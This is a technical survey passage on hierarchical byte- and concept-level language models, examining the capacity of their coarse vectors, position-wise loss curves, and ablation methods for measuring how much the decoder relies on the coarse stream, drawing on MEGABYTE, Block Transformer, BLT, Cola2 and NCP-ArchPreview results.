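A concept covers four tokens, so 224 bits per concept is 56 bits per token. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) note in *Continuous Autoregressive Language Models* that a token from a typical vocabulary carries only 15 to 18 bits. A choice of codes therefore has enough bits to specify the next four tokens three times over. A vector of the model's full width, with 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each, nominally holds 65,536 bits, about 300 times as many as the codes.

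But the concept module outputs an average of all the entries in a codebook, weighted by the probability it assigns to each, instead of choosing one. With two entries A and B, choosing would allow only two vectors, while averaging allows any point on the line between them, and a 70:30 mixture differs from a 71:29 one. With 128 entries there are 127 independent weights, so the 32 codebooks together allow up to 4,064 independent numbers in a vector of 4,096. The codebooks confine the vector to a certain region, but it can still vary in almost every direction within that region.

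The training loss doesn't favour picking codes outright either. It penalises the squared distance to a continuous target, and when several targets are possible, the guess with the lowest expected penalty is their average. The module also has separate connections to the upper token layers that bypass the codebooks. 224 bits would be an upper bound for a different model that picked its codes outright and sent nothing else.

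### Fitting 1,568 tokens into one vector

*Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again* (Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues, 2025) tested how much of a vector's nominal capacity a language model can use. The tests covered ordinary token models, both transformers and Mamba, but no hierarchical models.

They froze a pretrained model and placed one extra vector in front of each text, where the embedding of a first token would go. They started each text's vector from random values and adjusted it for up to 5,000 steps to raise the probability that the model assigned to the text. A text length counted as a success if the model's top prediction was right for more than 99% of the tokens when it received the true preceding tokens at every step (teacher forcing).

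With Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, the longest text successfully reproduced from one vector was 1,568 tokens. The vector replaces 1,568 token vectors, but it takes up more bits than the plain text it reproduces. Kuratov and colleagues also measured how many bits of surprise the vector removed from the text. The last column below shows that figure divided by the nominal capacity.

| Model | Width | Longest book extract, tokens | Longest random word list, tokens | Bits of surprise removed (books) | Share of nominal capacity |
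|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 768 | 80 | 65 | 396 | 3.2% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2,048 | 160 | 139 | 793 | 2.4% |
| Mamba-1.4B | 2,048 | 512 | 288 | 1,600 | 4.9% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2,048 | 512 | 316 | 2,120 | 6.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4,096 | 1,568 | 792 | 4,866 | 7.4% |

Bits describe the limit better than tokens do. Llama-3.1-8B could reproduce only half as many tokens of random words as of book text, but the vector removed nearly the same number of bits of surprise, 4,541 for random words and 4,866 for book text. Random words are harder to predict, so each uses more of the vector's capacity. A model could reproduce a text if the text's total surprise without the vector was below the model's limit. For longer texts the vector removed about the same number of bits, so a text of 10,000 bits would still have about 5,100 left for Llama-3.1-8B. The number of bits removed varied more in the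 Pythia models, where it was up to 46% higher for random words than for books.

How many bits a vector can hold depends on the model that reads it as well as on the vector itself. Three of the models in the table have vectors of the same size, yet they differ by a factor of almost three in the bits removed. Mezentsev and Oseledets (2025), in *Exploring the Hidden Capacity of LLMs for One-Step Text Generation*, give a more extreme example. They had frozen models output a whole text in a single pass, without feeding each token back in. The models produced no more than one token from one trained vector, but hundreds from two that were suitably arranged.

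A local decoder usually has far fewer layers than Llama-3.1-8B. In *Progressive Cramming*, Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues (2026) cut pretrained models down to their first few layers, repaired them with brief training and repeated the experiment. One vector held 97 tokens for a single layer of Llama-3.1-8B, 184 for two and 400 for four, compared with 1,438 for the full model. LOCAL64's decoder has two layers, both much narrower than Llama's. Tarasov and colleagues conclude that capacity rises steadily with depth and model size, but there were exceptions. SmolLM2-1.7B held more tokens with eight layers than with all 24, and with one to eight layers it held more than the larger SmolLM3-3B.

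Tarasov and colleagues also found a flaw in the 99% criterion. The remaining errors tended to fall on the first two tokens, and when a model generates freely, a wrong first token corrupts everything after it. At 1,568 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B scored 99.96% when given the true preceding tokens but only 40% when generating by itself. So they lengthened the text one token at a time and required every token to be right. The average was then 1,438 tokens, so the original result holds up fairly well under a stricter test. Changing the search procedure raised the average to 1,697, which shows that 1,568 was not the upper limit.

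### Why an optimised vector says little about a trained one

The experiment proves that vectors holding this much text exist, but not that a global model would produce one. The optimiser had access to the target text and adjusted the vector thousands of times to fit it. A global model in the designs considered here computes each coarse vector in one pass, from earlier text alone, and is trained to predict what comes next. Packing a page of old text into its output would do little to improve those predictions, because the model can already attend to its own internal vectors for earlier patches.

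Kuratov and colleagues optimised vectors for the same text several times, and the results were often no more alike than vectors for different texts. In every case they examined, points on the straight line between two solutions gave errors. Small changes of direction may therefore have no meaning in these optimised vectors, even where they would in a trained representation.

Tarasov and colleagues tested whether a model could use such a vector for anything besides recitation. They gave Llama-3.1-8B the opening of a passage from HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can choose the right continuation, and placed the optimised vector for that opening in front of it. If the vector represented the opening in a usable way, adding it should not have reduced accuracy. Accuracy fell from 62% to 41%, where guessing would give 25%. On a test that required written answers, accuracy fell almost to zero,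 while a random vector in the same place did little damage. Blocking attention to the optimised vector in the first several layers restored the HellaSwag score but left the model unable to recite the text. They call the mechanism "brittle steering", meaning that the vector pushes the model into producing one particular string and disrupts its ordinary processing.

A trained encoder gives a better idea of what a network can write into a vector in one pass. Shao and colleagues trained one to compress four tokens into ten numbers, from which a small decoder recovered over 99.9% of the tokens. But a tiny error in the numbers could produce completely unrelated text, and they found it practically impossible to train a language model to predict such vectors. When they used 128 numbers and added noise during training, the decoder still recovered over 99.9% of the tokens from vectors with substantial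 noise. This encoder, like the one in Cola2, reads the tokens it has to convey, so the result shows how few numbers are enough to identify a patch that is already known.

### Naming the next bytes and describing a forecast

A global model that works from past text has no access to the next patch, so it can usefully send only a forecast of it. Describing that forecast may take far more bits than identifying the patch that follows.

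Take a single binary outcome Y, which is 1 with probability q. Suppose that the past text determines q, and that q is equally likely to be any of 1,024 evenly spaced values between 0 and 1. Naming the outcome takes one bit. Sending q exactly takes log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits. Yet q reduces the average uncertainty about Y only from 1 bit to about 0.72, so the predictive information is

I(Y; q) = 1 − 0.72 = 0.28 bits

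A vector that carries q perfectly thus stores ten bits but provides only about a quarter of a bit of information about the outcome. The gap is expected, because the other 9.7 bits specify the odds, which an observer cannot recover from a single outcome. Most of those bits are also unnecessary, since rounding q to 16 levels, or four bits, would raise the average surprise by only about 0.002 bits.

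*Computational Mechanics* gives the general result, a theorem that the information shared between a stochastic process's past and future is only a lower bound on the memory needed to predict the process optimally. An optimal predictor must distinguish any two pasts that lead to different probabilities for the future, even if the difference rarely shows in what happens next. *Time's Barbed Arrow* (2009) likewise distinguishes between the information the past communicates to the future and the information that must be stored in the present.

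For LOCAL64, the average surprise of a four-byte patch is about 3.9 bits, and 32 bits are enough to specify any patch. The coarse vector can hold far more than that, but it cannot hold an arbitrary probability distribution over patches. There are 256⁴, or about 4.3 billion, possible patches, so such a distribution has about four million times as many free numbers as the vector.

The local decoder makes this manageable by supplying much of the distribution. Yu and colleagues use the example of a patch that is "cat" or "dog" with equal probability. A model that predicted each letter independently would also give probability to "cag" and "dot". An autoregressive decoder can choose "c" or "d" first, then predict the remaining letters based on that choice. The coarse vector still has to convey both candidate words and their odds, although only one word will appear, but the spelling can come from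 the decoder's weights. The number of bits a good forecast needs in practice depends on how much the decoder can fill in and how much extra loss is tolerable. Neither can be determined from the vector's width.

An auditor therefore can't conclude from a small predictive score that the coarse stream holds little information. If removing the stream raised the loss by half a bit per patch, the stream could still hold more than half a bit per patch. It might hold a detailed list of alternatives, most of which never appeared in the text, and those alternatives could be the most interesting part for a monitor.

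### What a capacity figure can rule out

A capacity limit holds whatever the model learned. If NCP-ArchPreview really chose one entry per codebook and had no other route for information, a single concept could carry at most 224 bits, too few for a random 256-bit encryption key. Probes and ablations cannot guarantee this, because failing to find the key may only mean that the method was too weak.

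The guarantee is easy to lose, though. Two successive concepts could together hold the key, so the count has to include every coarse vector that the decoder can reach. In LOCAL64, the local attention reaches back about 32 patches, which gives over half a million nominal bits. With a bypass, the key can reach the decoder without entering the coarse stream.

Even a strict limit on capacity would not rule out shorter secrets. A random password of twelve printable characters has about 79 bits, which would fit easily into one discrete concept, or nominally into five of the 1,024 numbers in a LOCAL64 coarse vector. For the continuous streams in current models, capacity rules out almost nothing that an auditor would worry about, but it is also not evidence that any such content is present.

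## What do losses at each position reveal without any intervention?

The coarse stream's capacity is only an upper limit on how much information it carries. The easiest evidence of what it contributes comes from an ordinary evaluation, which already records the loss on every byte. Averaging these losses by position in the patch gives one curve, and averaging them by position in the context window gives another. Neither requires changing the model.

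### Loss within a patch

MEGABYTE cuts text every eight bytes, regardless of word boundaries. Over a long text, each of the eight positions therefore gets the same mixture of easy and hard bytes, and a perfect predictor would have the same average loss at every position. Any difference in average loss between positions must come from information that never reached the decoder or from the decoder's own error.

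Yu and colleagues found that the loss rises towards the end of the patch, which they attribute to growing reliance on the weaker local model. Their remedy, strided inference, is also a controlled test because the model scores the same text twice. The patch boundaries shift by half a patch the second time, so a byte at position 6 in one pass is at position 2 in the other. Keeping only the predictions for the first half of each patch covers the whole text, but takes twice the computation. On PG-19, a collection of English books from before 1919, this lowered the loss from 0.9079 to 0.8926 bits per byte (BPB).

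These two scores give the size of the slope. The basic score is the average of the first-half and second-half losses, and the strided score is the first-half loss alone, so the second-half loss is about

2 · 0.9079 − 0.8926 = 0.9232 BPB

A byte's loss is about 3.4% higher when it falls in the second half of a patch than when it falls in the first. The text and weights are the same in both passes, so the difference must come from where the patch boundaries fall.

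The Block Transformer's loss curve is U-shaped instead. In blocks of four tokens, Ho and colleagues found that the loss is high at the first token, falls, and rises again towards the end. The first token is hard because the decoder has only the context embedding to predict it from. Ho and colleagues attribute the later rise to a lack of global context in the embedding. They also varied how a fixed number of parameters was split between the global model and the local decoder. At all three model sizes they tried, a larger global model mainly lowered the loss at the first position, and a larger decoder lowered it at the later ones.

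In a model without a bypass, the first position is the only one where the loss directly measures the coarse stream's contribution. Whatever makes the decoder's prediction there better than a fixed guess came through the stream:

usable information about the first byte ≥ loss using byte frequencies alone − loss at the first position

For example, if predicting from byte frequencies alone gave a loss of 4.5 bits and the first-position loss were 1.5 bits, the stream would supply at least three usable bits. The loss curve can therefore be highest where the coarse vector contributes most. At later positions the decoder also has the earlier bytes of the patch, so the only way to find its loss without the coarse stream is to remove the stream.

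### How large should the global model be?

The two groups disagree about how to divide a model between its global and local parts. Yu and colleagues favour a much larger global model, based on three versions of MEGABYTE that they trained on the same data with about the same computation. The fourth column below lists the estimated computation per byte. The estimate is the number of local parameters plus one eighth of the global parameters, because the global model runs once every eight bytes.

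| Global parameters | Local parameters | Total | Parameters used per byte | BPB on PG-19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 350M | 290M | 640M | 334M | 1.014 |
| 760M | 262M | 1,022M | 357M | 1.002 |
| 1,300M | 218M | 1,518M | 381M | 0.991 |

The best model has a ratio of about 6:1. It also has 2.4 times as many parameters as the worst and uses about 14% more computation by this estimate. Under a compute limit, removing one local parameter frees enough computation for eight global ones, so models with a large global model do better in this comparison partly because they can have more parameters overall.

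Ho and colleagues favour an even split for four-token blocks because they instead hold the total number of parameters fixed. Under that limit, moving parameters into the local decoder increases the computation per token. By the same estimate, a model of N parameters uses 0.36N per token at 6:1 and 0.63N at 1:1, so the even split gets about 75% more computation. The best ratio also depended on block length, with a larger global model working better for shorter blocks and a larger local decoder for longer ones.

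Both groups can therefore be right. Ho and colleagues note that a larger global share would greatly reduce training computation for a small loss in quality. They prefer the even split partly because a decoder that attends only within a block has very little stored data to fetch, which makes generation fast. Their models generated text more than 1.5 times as fast as their token-level version of MEGABYTE.

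A fairer comparison would hold both parameter count and computation constant. *ConceptMoE* (2026) does this when comparing hierarchical models with ordinary ones. It uses mixture-of-experts networks, which run only some of their parameters for each token. The same approach could be used to compare different global-to-local splits.

But even the best split would not measure throughput, because a decoder paired with a very large global model could still use little of what it receives.

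### Is an outdated coarse vector to blame?

By the eighth byte of a patch, the decoder has seen seven bytes that the global model has not processed. *Scratchpad Patching* (Zheng, Bashlovkina et al., 2026) calls this delay patch lag and tries to remove it. Whenever a small auxiliary network is sufficiently uncertain about the next byte inside a patch, the method pools the bytes written so far into a temporary vector, runs it through the global model and gives the decoder the result. The model later discards the temporary vectors, so it still stores only one vector per patch.

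Refreshing helped, as we would expect if patch lag causes much of the loss. The table compares the results for fixed eight-byte patches with those of a model that runs its full network at every byte.

| Model and training data | Patches | Patches with refresh | Every byte |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500M parameters, 100 billion bytes | 0.7833 BPB | 0.7425 | 0.7283 |
| 2B parameters, 100 billion bytes | 0.7295 BPB | 0.6920 | 0.6933 |
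| 2B parameters, 400 billion bytes | 0.6691 BPB | 0.6345 | 0.6366 |

Refreshing recovered about three quarters of what was lost to patching in the small model and all of it in the larger ones. With 16-byte patches, where the lag is longer, refreshing raised average accuracy on eight language tests from 48.0% to 54.2%, compared with 54.1% for the byte-level model.

The refreshed models may have done better simply because they computed more. With eight-byte patches, their global model ran about once every three bytes instead of once every eight, and training took 1.74 times as much computation. Zheng and colleagues also compared models at equal training computation. Refreshing matched or beat the plain version for three of the four ways of drawing patch boundaries, but made the version with H-Net's learned boundaries worse. On natural language, refreshing at every byte was also slightly worse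 than refreshing selectively. More computation alone therefore doesn't explain the gains, although each result comes from a single training run and small differences could be chance.

The decoder in these models can bypass the coarse stream because it attends to the entire text. A refresh therefore gives it only the large network's processing of text it already had. In Shannon's sense the coarse stream adds zero bits with or without a refresh, but a refresh lowers the loss by making the information more usable. At least in this design, a decoder with an outdated vector seems to lack some of the large network's computation rather than any of the text.

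Zheng and colleagues' BPB scores average over all positions, so they don't show whether the gain falls on late bytes. Large effects on a few bytes can also barely change the average. Vera Zúñiga (2026), in *Easy to anticipate, hard to compute*, rebuilt the method in tiny models of 0.2 million parameters, with 16-byte patches, and tested them on worked solutions to school mathematics problems. The models were scored on the share of final answers they got exactly right when given the true preceding text. Refreshing at uncertain bytes scored 5.6%, no better than refreshing at random places (5.9%) or not at all (6.1%). Refreshing where answers start scored 38.1%, although one of the five training runs reached only 8.3%. The four successful runs had a BPB less than 2% below that of the runs that refreshed at uncertain bytes or random places, so the average barely reflected the difference in accuracy.

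### Loss across the context window

The second curve plots loss against the amount of earlier text available. Suppose the loss is lower at byte 8,000 of the window than at byte 4,000. The model has the preceding 4,000 bytes at both positions, so if the text at both is equally hard to predict, the improvement must come from text further back. PG-19 should meet this condition fairly well, because its books average 411,404 bytes and most windows begin partway through a book.

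Yu and colleagues found that the probability MEGABYTE assigns to the correct byte keeps rising across its window of 8,192 bytes. Ho and colleagues found the same trend for the Block Transformer on PG-19, across windows of 2,048 tokens and, for a 170-million-parameter model, 8,192 tokens.

This is strong evidence for the Block Transformer, which has no bypass, because all the improvement from distant text came through the coarse stream. The improvement is a lower bound on what the stream carries, since the stream also carries information from nearby blocks. The evidence for MEGABYTE is nearly as strong. Yu and colleagues treat cross-patch attention as part of the standard model when they test individual components, so their curve may come from a version with a bypass. But that bypass is far too short to explain gains after several thousand bytes.

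A similar curve from a model with a wide bypass would be weak evidence. According to *When the next byte's type is fixed* (Vera Zúñiga, 2026), BLT-1B, a one-billion-parameter release of the Byte Latent Transformer, has nine layers in its local decoder. With windows of 512 bytes, information from about 4,600 bytes back could reach a prediction without passing through the global model. In H-Net and NCP-ArchPreview, the bypass has no such limit, so the loss could fall across the entire window even if the coarse stream contributed nothing.

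A steady fall in loss also doesn't show what the distant text supplied, which might be only the subject and style of a book. To test for more exact information, Ho and colleagues hid a sentence containing a random seven-digit number among about 2,000 tokens of essays and asked for the number at the end. When the prompt repeated the wording of the hidden sentence, Block Transformers nearly always gave the right number. A random seven-digit number contains about 23 bits that can't be predicted from knowledge of English, so those bits must have passed through the coarse stream, perhaps spread over more than one vector. This result is more informative to an auditor than the curve, because a password could pass through the stream in the same way. When the wording differed, accuracy was much lower for both Block Transformers and ordinary transformers, so those failures don't show that the number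 was missing from the stream.

### Hard bytes and dependent bytes

Fixed patches keep position and difficulty apart, but many newer models place their boundaries according to the text. BLT starts a patch where the next byte is uncertain, so hard bytes collect at the first position by design. Neitemeier, Serra and colleagues (2026), in *SOMBRERO*, measure this tendency as boundary enrichment:

B = average surprise at patch starts / average surprise over all bytes

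They train their model to place boundaries at hard bytes, and count a high B as a success because the heavier computation then happens where prediction is difficult. The loss curve of such a model starts high regardless of what the coarse stream contributes. A difference between two models' curves may likewise come only from their boundary rules.

One partial remedy is to subtract the loss of an ordinary transformer on the same tokens, which removes the difficulty both models share. *Dynamic Large Concept Models* (2025) reports this comparison for a model whose patches average about four tokens. The hierarchical model did better at the first three positions and from about the seventeenth onwards, with mixed results in between. The late gains are hard to interpret because only unusually long patches have a seventeenth token, and these may contain unusual text. The model also has a token-level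 bypass, so even the early gains may come from parts of the architecture other than the coarse stream.

Subtracting difficulty still doesn't isolate dependence on the stream. In the same mathematics solutions, BLT-1B got 97.0% of final answers right when given the true preceding text, so these bytes were easy for it. Accuracy fell to 78.3% when Vera Zúñiga removed the patch start at the answer, which left the decoder with an older coarse vector. Most of these answers repeat a number that ends a few bytes earlier, so the decoder could have copied them through the bypass but apparently relied on the fresh vector instead. Some of the drop may come from the unfamiliar patch layout.

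Uncertainty can also change while the calculation stays the same. After an equals sign, the next byte is almost certainly a digit, which limits its entropy to about log₂ 10 = 3.32 bits, however unsure the model is about which digit. With patch starts limited to about 10% of bytes, BLT-1B's entropy rule started a patch at only 19% of the values that followed an equals sign. Vera Zúñiga reports in the second paper that replacing the sign with the word "is" raised this to 66%, although the values were the same.

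Loss can also be high where a fresh coarse vector does not help. On calculated values in computer-generated program traces, BLT-1B was right only 20.5% of the time even with its usual patches. Under the 10% limit its accuracy fell to 10.0%, and forcing a patch start at every such value left it at 9.7%. These bytes have a high loss because the model cannot do the arithmetic.

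## How much worse are predictions when the coarse stream is removed or replaced?

The loss in an ordinary evaluation reflects both how hard each byte is to predict and how much the decoder depends on the coarse stream. To separate the two, an ablation experiment removes or overwrites the stream, scores the same text again and measures how much the loss rises. The result depends heavily on what replaces the stream and on whether the decoder was ever run without it during training.

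### Ways to remove the stream

One method is to train a second model without the global model and compare its loss with the original's. The other is to keep the trained model and overwrite its coarse vectors during evaluation. The local decoder still needs an input of the right size, so the experimenter has to choose what to replace the vectors with.

| Replacement | What the decoder receives for each patch |
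|---|---|
| Zeros | A vector of zeros |
| Mean | The average coarse vector over a large sample of text |
| Random draw | A vector picked at random, either from real ones or from a noise distribution |
| Shuffling | The real coarse vector of a different patch |
| Optimal constant | One fixed vector, tuned to keep the loss as low as possible |

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) calls an ablation total if the replacement is statistically independent of the input. Zeros, the mean and a vector from an unrelated text all meet this condition. Shuffling within a single document doesn't, because another patch's vector still indicates the document's language and subject. It may even reveal the bytes to be predicted, since the global model computes a later patch's vector from text that includes them. Shuffling should therefore exchange vectors between documents. Adding noise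 to a vector is only a partial ablation, and the next section covers it.

The experimenter also has to decide how many vectors to overwrite. Overwriting only the latest one in LOCAL64 measures what that vector adds to the older ones, which the decoder can still access. In NCP-ArchPreview, zeroing only the predicted vector would leave the concept module's other connections in place.

### What the loss gap measures

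As before, let Y be the text to predict, H the coarse stream and L everything that reaches the decoder by other routes. If Y is a single byte, L includes the earlier bytes of its patch. The decoder's average surprise splits exactly into two parts, a decomposition that Guo and colleagues use for Cola2:

loss = H(Y | decoder's inputs) + KL

The first part is the uncertainty that remains even with the best use of the inputs. KL, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average number of extra bits that the decoder pays because its probabilities differ from the best ones. It is never negative. With the stream intact, and then with a replacement that is independent of the text, the losses are

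intact loss = H(Y | L, H) + KL(intact)

ablated loss = H(Y | L) + KL(ablated)

Subtracting the first from the second gives the loss gap:

gap = I(Y; H | L) + KL(ablated) − KL(intact)

The gap therefore equals the conditional predictive information only if the decoder's prediction error is the same in both conditions. The error usually differs, because training reduced it for real coarse vectors but did not prepare the decoder for a vector of zeros or one from another text.

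A coin flip shows how large the effect can be. Let Y be a fair coin, let H be a copy of Y, and let L be empty. The trained decoder assigns 99% probability to the outcome in H, so its intact loss is about 0.01 bits. The experimenter then replaces H with the result of an unrelated flip. Half the time the replacement matches Y and the loss stays at 0.01 bits. The other half, the decoder assigns only 1% to the true outcome, for a loss of 6.64 bits. The average loss is 3.33 bits, so the gap is 3.31 bits. H holds only one bit, and the excess of about 2.3 bits comes entirely from confident errors.

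If L also held a copy of Y that the decoder had never learned to use, the gap would still be 3.31 bits, even though the conditional predictive information, I(Y; H | L), would be zero. In NCP-ArchPreview, I(Y; H | L) is always zero, so any gap from overwriting the concept module's prediction would consist only of the two error terms.

The gap can also be too small. A decoder that makes poor use of H has a large KL(intact), which the formula subtracts. The gap is negative if the decoder predicts better without the stream.

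### Missing information and false information

Li and Janson distinguish two ways a replacement can do damage: deletion, which removes information the model needs, and spoofing, which inserts false information. Spoofing makes the model treat the input as a different one, or puts it into internal states that no training text produced. Suppose shuffling replaces the coarse vector for part of a legal contract with one from a page of a cookery book. The decoder loses its information about the contract and also gets strong evidence for words like "butter", which conflicts with the legal phrasing in the nearby bytes. Shuffling can therefore worsen predictions by more than the loss of information alone would.

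Replacing the coarse vectors with zeros can also mislead, because LOCAL64's global model normalises its output, so the decoder never receives anything close to a zero vector in training. Replacing them with their mean has a similar problem, because real vectors point in different directions and their average may resemble none of them.

To minimize spoofing, Li and Janson search for the constant vector that gives the lowest loss, starting from the mean and adjusting it by gradient descent. They prove that no total ablation can give a smaller gap than the best constant, because the loss from a random replacement is an average of the losses each replacement would give as a constant, and an average cannot be lower than its lowest member.

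Li and Janson compared the methods on GPT-2-small, an ordinary transformer, using sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which the model should continue with "John". They ablated each attention head and feed-forward block separately. For the median component, the gap with the optimal constant was 11% of the gap with zeros, 33% of the gap with the mean and 18% of the gap with a random draw. At least two thirds of a typical measurement by the usual methods was therefore spoofing. Using zeros also changed how the components ranked in importance. The rank correlation with a more careful method, which takes the replacement from the same sentence with different names, was 0.59 for zeros and 0.91 for the optimal constant.

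These percentages may not carry over to a coarse stream. A single attention head is one of many sources for a prediction, whereas the context embedding is the Block Transformer decoder's only source of information about earlier text, so deletion could account for much more of the gap there. Li and Janson also measured the loss against the original model's predictions, not against the true next word. Even the best constant may distort predictions a little, since the decoder could respond to any value as if it carried information about the text. But tuning one vector takes little compute, and Li and Janson's result is a good reason not to report only the gap measured with zeros.

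Retraining the decoder without the stream goes one step further. A retrained decoder of the same design could always imitate the original decoder with the best constant built in, so if training found the best possible weights, the gaps would come in this order:

retrained decoder ≤ optimal constant ≤ zeros, mean or random draw

The gap in loss between the original model and a decoder retrained without the stream estimates conditional usable information. Replacing the stream with the optimal constant, without retraining, raises the loss further. This second increase measures dependence without unique information. The decoder could have learned to get this information by other routes, but didn't because it had the stream. Any additional increase from using a cruder replacement than the optimal constant is spoofing.

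### Preparing the decoder for a missing stream

Retraining has a precedent in ordinary transformers. *What Context Features Can Transformer Language Models Use?* (2021) describes models trained from scratch on deliberately degraded context and scored on held-out text. Results are on a scale where a value near 0 means the degradation removed almost no usable information and a value near 1 means it removed almost all of it. Because each model is trained and tested under the same conditions, the scores aren't distorted by errors that come from a model meeting degraded context for the first time. However, each kind of degradation requires a new training run.

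Randomly dropping the latents during training takes less compute, because a single model can then supply both scores. When Guo and colleagues drop a latent in Cola2, they remove it for the current block only and leave the earlier tokens in place. The decoder learns to predict from L alone, so training reduces KL(ablated) as well as KL(intact). This didn't harm the model in their tests. Raising the share of dropped latents from 20% to 40% improved accuracy by a little over two points on LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage. Raising it to 70% brought no further gain.

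The method has two drawbacks as a measurement. The same weights have to handle both conditions, so either error may be higher than a specialised decoder would achieve. Dropping the latent during training also changes the model being studied. A decoder that lacked the latent for 40% of its training blocks will probably depend on it less than one that always had it, so the result is weak evidence about models trained in the ordinary way. For a finished model, an experimenter could instead copy the decoder, train the copy briefly with the stream missing, and use it only for the ablated score.

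### Cola2 with corrupted latents

Guo and colleagues also corrupted Cola2's latents at test time and measured LAMBADA accuracy.

| Latents | LAMBADA accuracy | Change, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 46.5% | |
| Zeroed | 41.2% | −5.3 |
| Resampled | 39.3% | −7.2 |
| Shuffled | 34.3% | −12.2 |

Zeroing the latents does the least damage because it matches the dropped condition from training. Guo and colleagues say shuffled latents do the most because they statistically resemble real ones but have the wrong meaning, which the decoder follows. They don't explain why random latents fall in between. A plausible reason is that a random latent is unfamiliar to the decoder but doesn't steer it as consistently towards some other text.

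Zeroed latents contain no information about the passage, but the model still gets 41.2% right. Missing information can therefore explain at most 5.3 of the 12.2 points lost to shuffling, and the other 6.9 must come from the misleading content. Cola2's latents also determine how many tokens each span gets, so if they were shuffled before that step, some of the loss may come from wrong span lengths. The shuffling result is still useful to an auditor because it shows that the content of the latents affects what Cola2 writes.

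None of these figures converts into bits. LAMBADA accuracy counts only whether the model's answer is right. If the probability of the correct word falls from 0.9 to 0.6, the surprise rises by 0.58 bits but the answer stays right. If it falls from 0.51 to 0.49 and another word becomes more likely, the surprise rises by only 0.06 bits but the answer becomes wrong. A drop of 5.3 points is also a net figure, since corruption may correct some answers and spoil others. Measuring the loss instead would not fully solve the problem for Cola2, because its decoder fills in masked tokens over several steps and its training loss therefore does not give the probability of the whole text.

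A separate comparison by Guo and colleagues shows that removing the latent can raise or lower accuracy, depending on the settings. When Cola2 generates text, it can run the decoder both with and without the current latent and blend the two sets of output scores. Accuracy was 37.0% with the latent at full weight, 43.5% without it, and 44.7% with the best blend, which gives the scores computed with the latent only a tenth of the weight. Removing the latent therefore lowers accuracy by 1.2 points compared with the best blend but raises it by 6.5 points compared with full weight.

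This is probably because the decoder learned from latents of the true text but generates from the diffusion model's proposals, which are often wrong. In the formula, KL(intact) is large at generation time. An informative stream can still make predictions worse if the decoder gives it too much weight.

### MEGABYTE retrained without its global model

The clearest figures in bits come from a 2023 experiment in which Yu and colleagues retrained MEGABYTE without its global model on arXiv papers, audio recordings and ImageNet images of 256 by 256 pixels. The last column of the table below gives the rise per byte multiplied by the patch length.

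| Data | Bytes per patch | Full model, BPB | Without global model, BPB | Rise per byte, bits | Rise per patch, bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv text | 8 | 0.687 | 1.373 | 0.686 | 5.5 |
| Audio | 32 | 3.477 | 3.659 | 0.182 | 5.8 |
| Images | 192 | 3.158 | 3.181 | 0.023 | 4.4 |

On text, the average surprise of a patch doubled from 5.5 to 11.0 bits. The global model appears to matter thirty times as much for text as for images when measured per byte, but the three results are similar when measured per patch. An image patch covers 8 by 8 pixels, or 192 bytes, so the local decoder can use about 95 earlier bytes of the same patch on average, and any help that the global model gives with the first few bytes is averaged over all 192.

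The audio and image figures deserve some caution because Yu and colleagues' list of configurations shows only a local model for the text ablation but includes a global model in the corresponding audio and image rows. This may be a copying error, but it leaves some doubt about what they removed. The image gap is also small enough for chance to be a concern, though at 0.023 BPB it is well above the 0.003 BPB that, as a rough guide, was the most the scores moved after a minor change, adding a small convolutional network to the patch embedder.

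In the text comparison, the local-only model had a larger decoder than the full model, with 350 million parameters in 24 layers compared with 262 million in 18. Yu and colleagues matched the models' time per byte and trained them all on the same amount of data, so they gave the local-only model the computation that the global model no longer used. The result therefore shows how much a global model helps for a fixed amount of computation. With a decoder of the original size, the gap would probably have been larger.

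The local-only model probably also had access to more than the current patch. With no earlier text, the first byte of a patch would take over four bits to encode. That would leave at most seven bits for the other seven bytes, or about one bit each, with no more than seven bytes of context. This is hardly plausible when the full model uses 0.687 bits per byte with a window of 8,192 bytes. Cross-patch attention would explain the score, since over 24 layers it could bring in text from up to 192 bytes back. If so, the 5.5 bits per patch are what the global model adds to a decoder that already has a couple of hundred bytes of context. In a model without cross-patch attention, the coarse stream would have to supply more.

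Removing cross-patch attention instead slightly improved the score on text, from 0.687 to 0.678 BPB. Matching computation complicates this result too, because the model without cross-patch attention had larger networks, with 921 million global and 350 million local parameters instead of 758 million and 262 million. On audio the score hardly changed. On images it rose from 3.158 to 3.259, more than four times the rise from removing the global model. Pixels just across a patch border help predict the next pixel, and cross-patch attention supplies them directly.

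Yu and colleagues also removed the local decoder, which left a global model that predicts the bytes of a patch independently of one another. This model scored 1.263 BPB on text, 5.955 on audio and 4.768 on images. On text, removing either network nearly doubles the loss. These increases can't be converted into the percentage that each network contributes, because each increase depends on what the remaining network can do alone.

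### Adding a module is a different test

NCP-ArchPreview has much more careful controls than MEGABYTE, but they test something different, namely how adding its concept module compares with adding ordinary layers. The module adds as many parameters as eight ordinary layers but only about as much computation as two, because it runs once every four tokens. The *NCP-ArchPreview Technical Report* compares a 32-layer base model plus this module with ordinary transformers of 34 layers (the same computation) and 40 layers (the same size). Over the first 200 billion training tokens, NCP-ArchPreview did substantially better than the 34-layer model and came close to the 40-layer one while using 85% as much computation as the latter.

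The team also added the parts one at a time. The concept module alone lowered the loss, and extra connections between layers and the objective of predicting the next concept each lowered it further. In a test at the one-billion-parameter scale, the extra connections lowered the loss by 0.032 nats per token. Most of that, 0.027 nats, came from connections inside each module, which an ordinary transformer could also have. A fair estimate of the coarse stream's contribution therefore requires a control model with these connections.

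The technical report includes such a control at three billion parameters. It compares two models with the same kind of extra connections and almost the same computation, one with four concept layers in the middle and the other with a single ordinary layer there. Averaged over 150 billion training tokens, the concept model's loss was 0.0098 nats per token lower. That is 0.014 bits per token, or 0.06 bits per concept, roughly a hundredth of MEGABYTE's 5.5 bits per patch. Most of the gap between the two results is probably because MEGABYTE's local-only version lost nearly all of its distant context, while NCP-ArchPreview's control is a complete language model.

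These comparisons measure how much training with a concept module improves predictions, not how much a trained model relies on the module. The control model was trained without concepts from the start. In NCP-ArchPreview, the concept module may do some work that the token layers could otherwise have learned to do, in which case zeroing its output would make predictions much worse. Or the token layers may use the concepts only as a minor correction. A difference of 0.0098 nats is compatible with both possibilities.

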